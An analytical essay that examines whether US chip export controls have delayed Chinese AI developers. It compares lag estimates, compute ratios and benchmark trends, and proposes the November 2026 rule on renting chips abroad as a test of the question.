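The length of Chinese companies' lag in AI doesn't by itself show whether the controls have worked, though opponents often cite a lag of six months as proof of failure and supporters sometimes cite the same lag as proof of success. A lag of seven months, for example, is compatible with no delay from the controls if Chinese companies would have been that far behind anyway for lack of experience or data. If they would have been three months ahead with all the chips they wanted, the controls have delayed them by ten months.

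Companies can trail for reasons unrelated to chips. The American company Meta could buy freely from Nvidia, yet it released its equivalent of GPT-4, Llama-3-405B, more than a year after GPT-4. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came in May 2024, 14 months after it, so Chinese developers were then doing about as well as a rich American company that was free of the controls. They have since shortened the lag to about half a year while the controls grew stricter, but they were also gaining experience in those years, and some were still using chips bought before the rules tightened.

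None of the testers estimated a date without the controls, but the formula can give a rough idea of the delay. At a ratio of six to one, the middle estimate for the end of 2025, it predicts a lag of about 8 months. If the United States had approved, and China had admitted, every H200-class chip that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell, the ratio would have been about two to one and the lag about 3 months. The 5-month difference is an estimate of the delay from the missing chips. Beijing caused part of that delay by blocking many imports itself. The true figure may also be smaller, since the formula overestimated the lags of DeepSeek and Z.ai by several months.

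The trend over time doesn't settle the question either. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch's gap for open models grew from three months to four. Doubling the compute ratio should add about three months to the gap. Two ways of counting on the same index differ by at least that much, so the controls could become twice as effective without a visible change in these figures.

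A lag in months also shrinks when the whole field speeds up. If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year instead of fifteenfold, a tenfold shortage would cause a lag of 8 months rather than 10, though the leader's tenfold advantage would be unchanged. thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, adding that "the months are denser now". The lag in months would matter to a defender who needs time to repair software before attackers get a new capability, but a general comparing the two countries' best systems on a given day would care more about the gap in capability.

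The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad may provide a better test. It affects Chinese companies unequally, since some had rented a great deal of compute in Southeast Asia and others had relied on chips at home. If a lack of compute is holding these companies back, the heavy renters should fall behind the others over the next year or two. If they don't, either the shortage matters less than the formula implies or they have found chips elsewhere.
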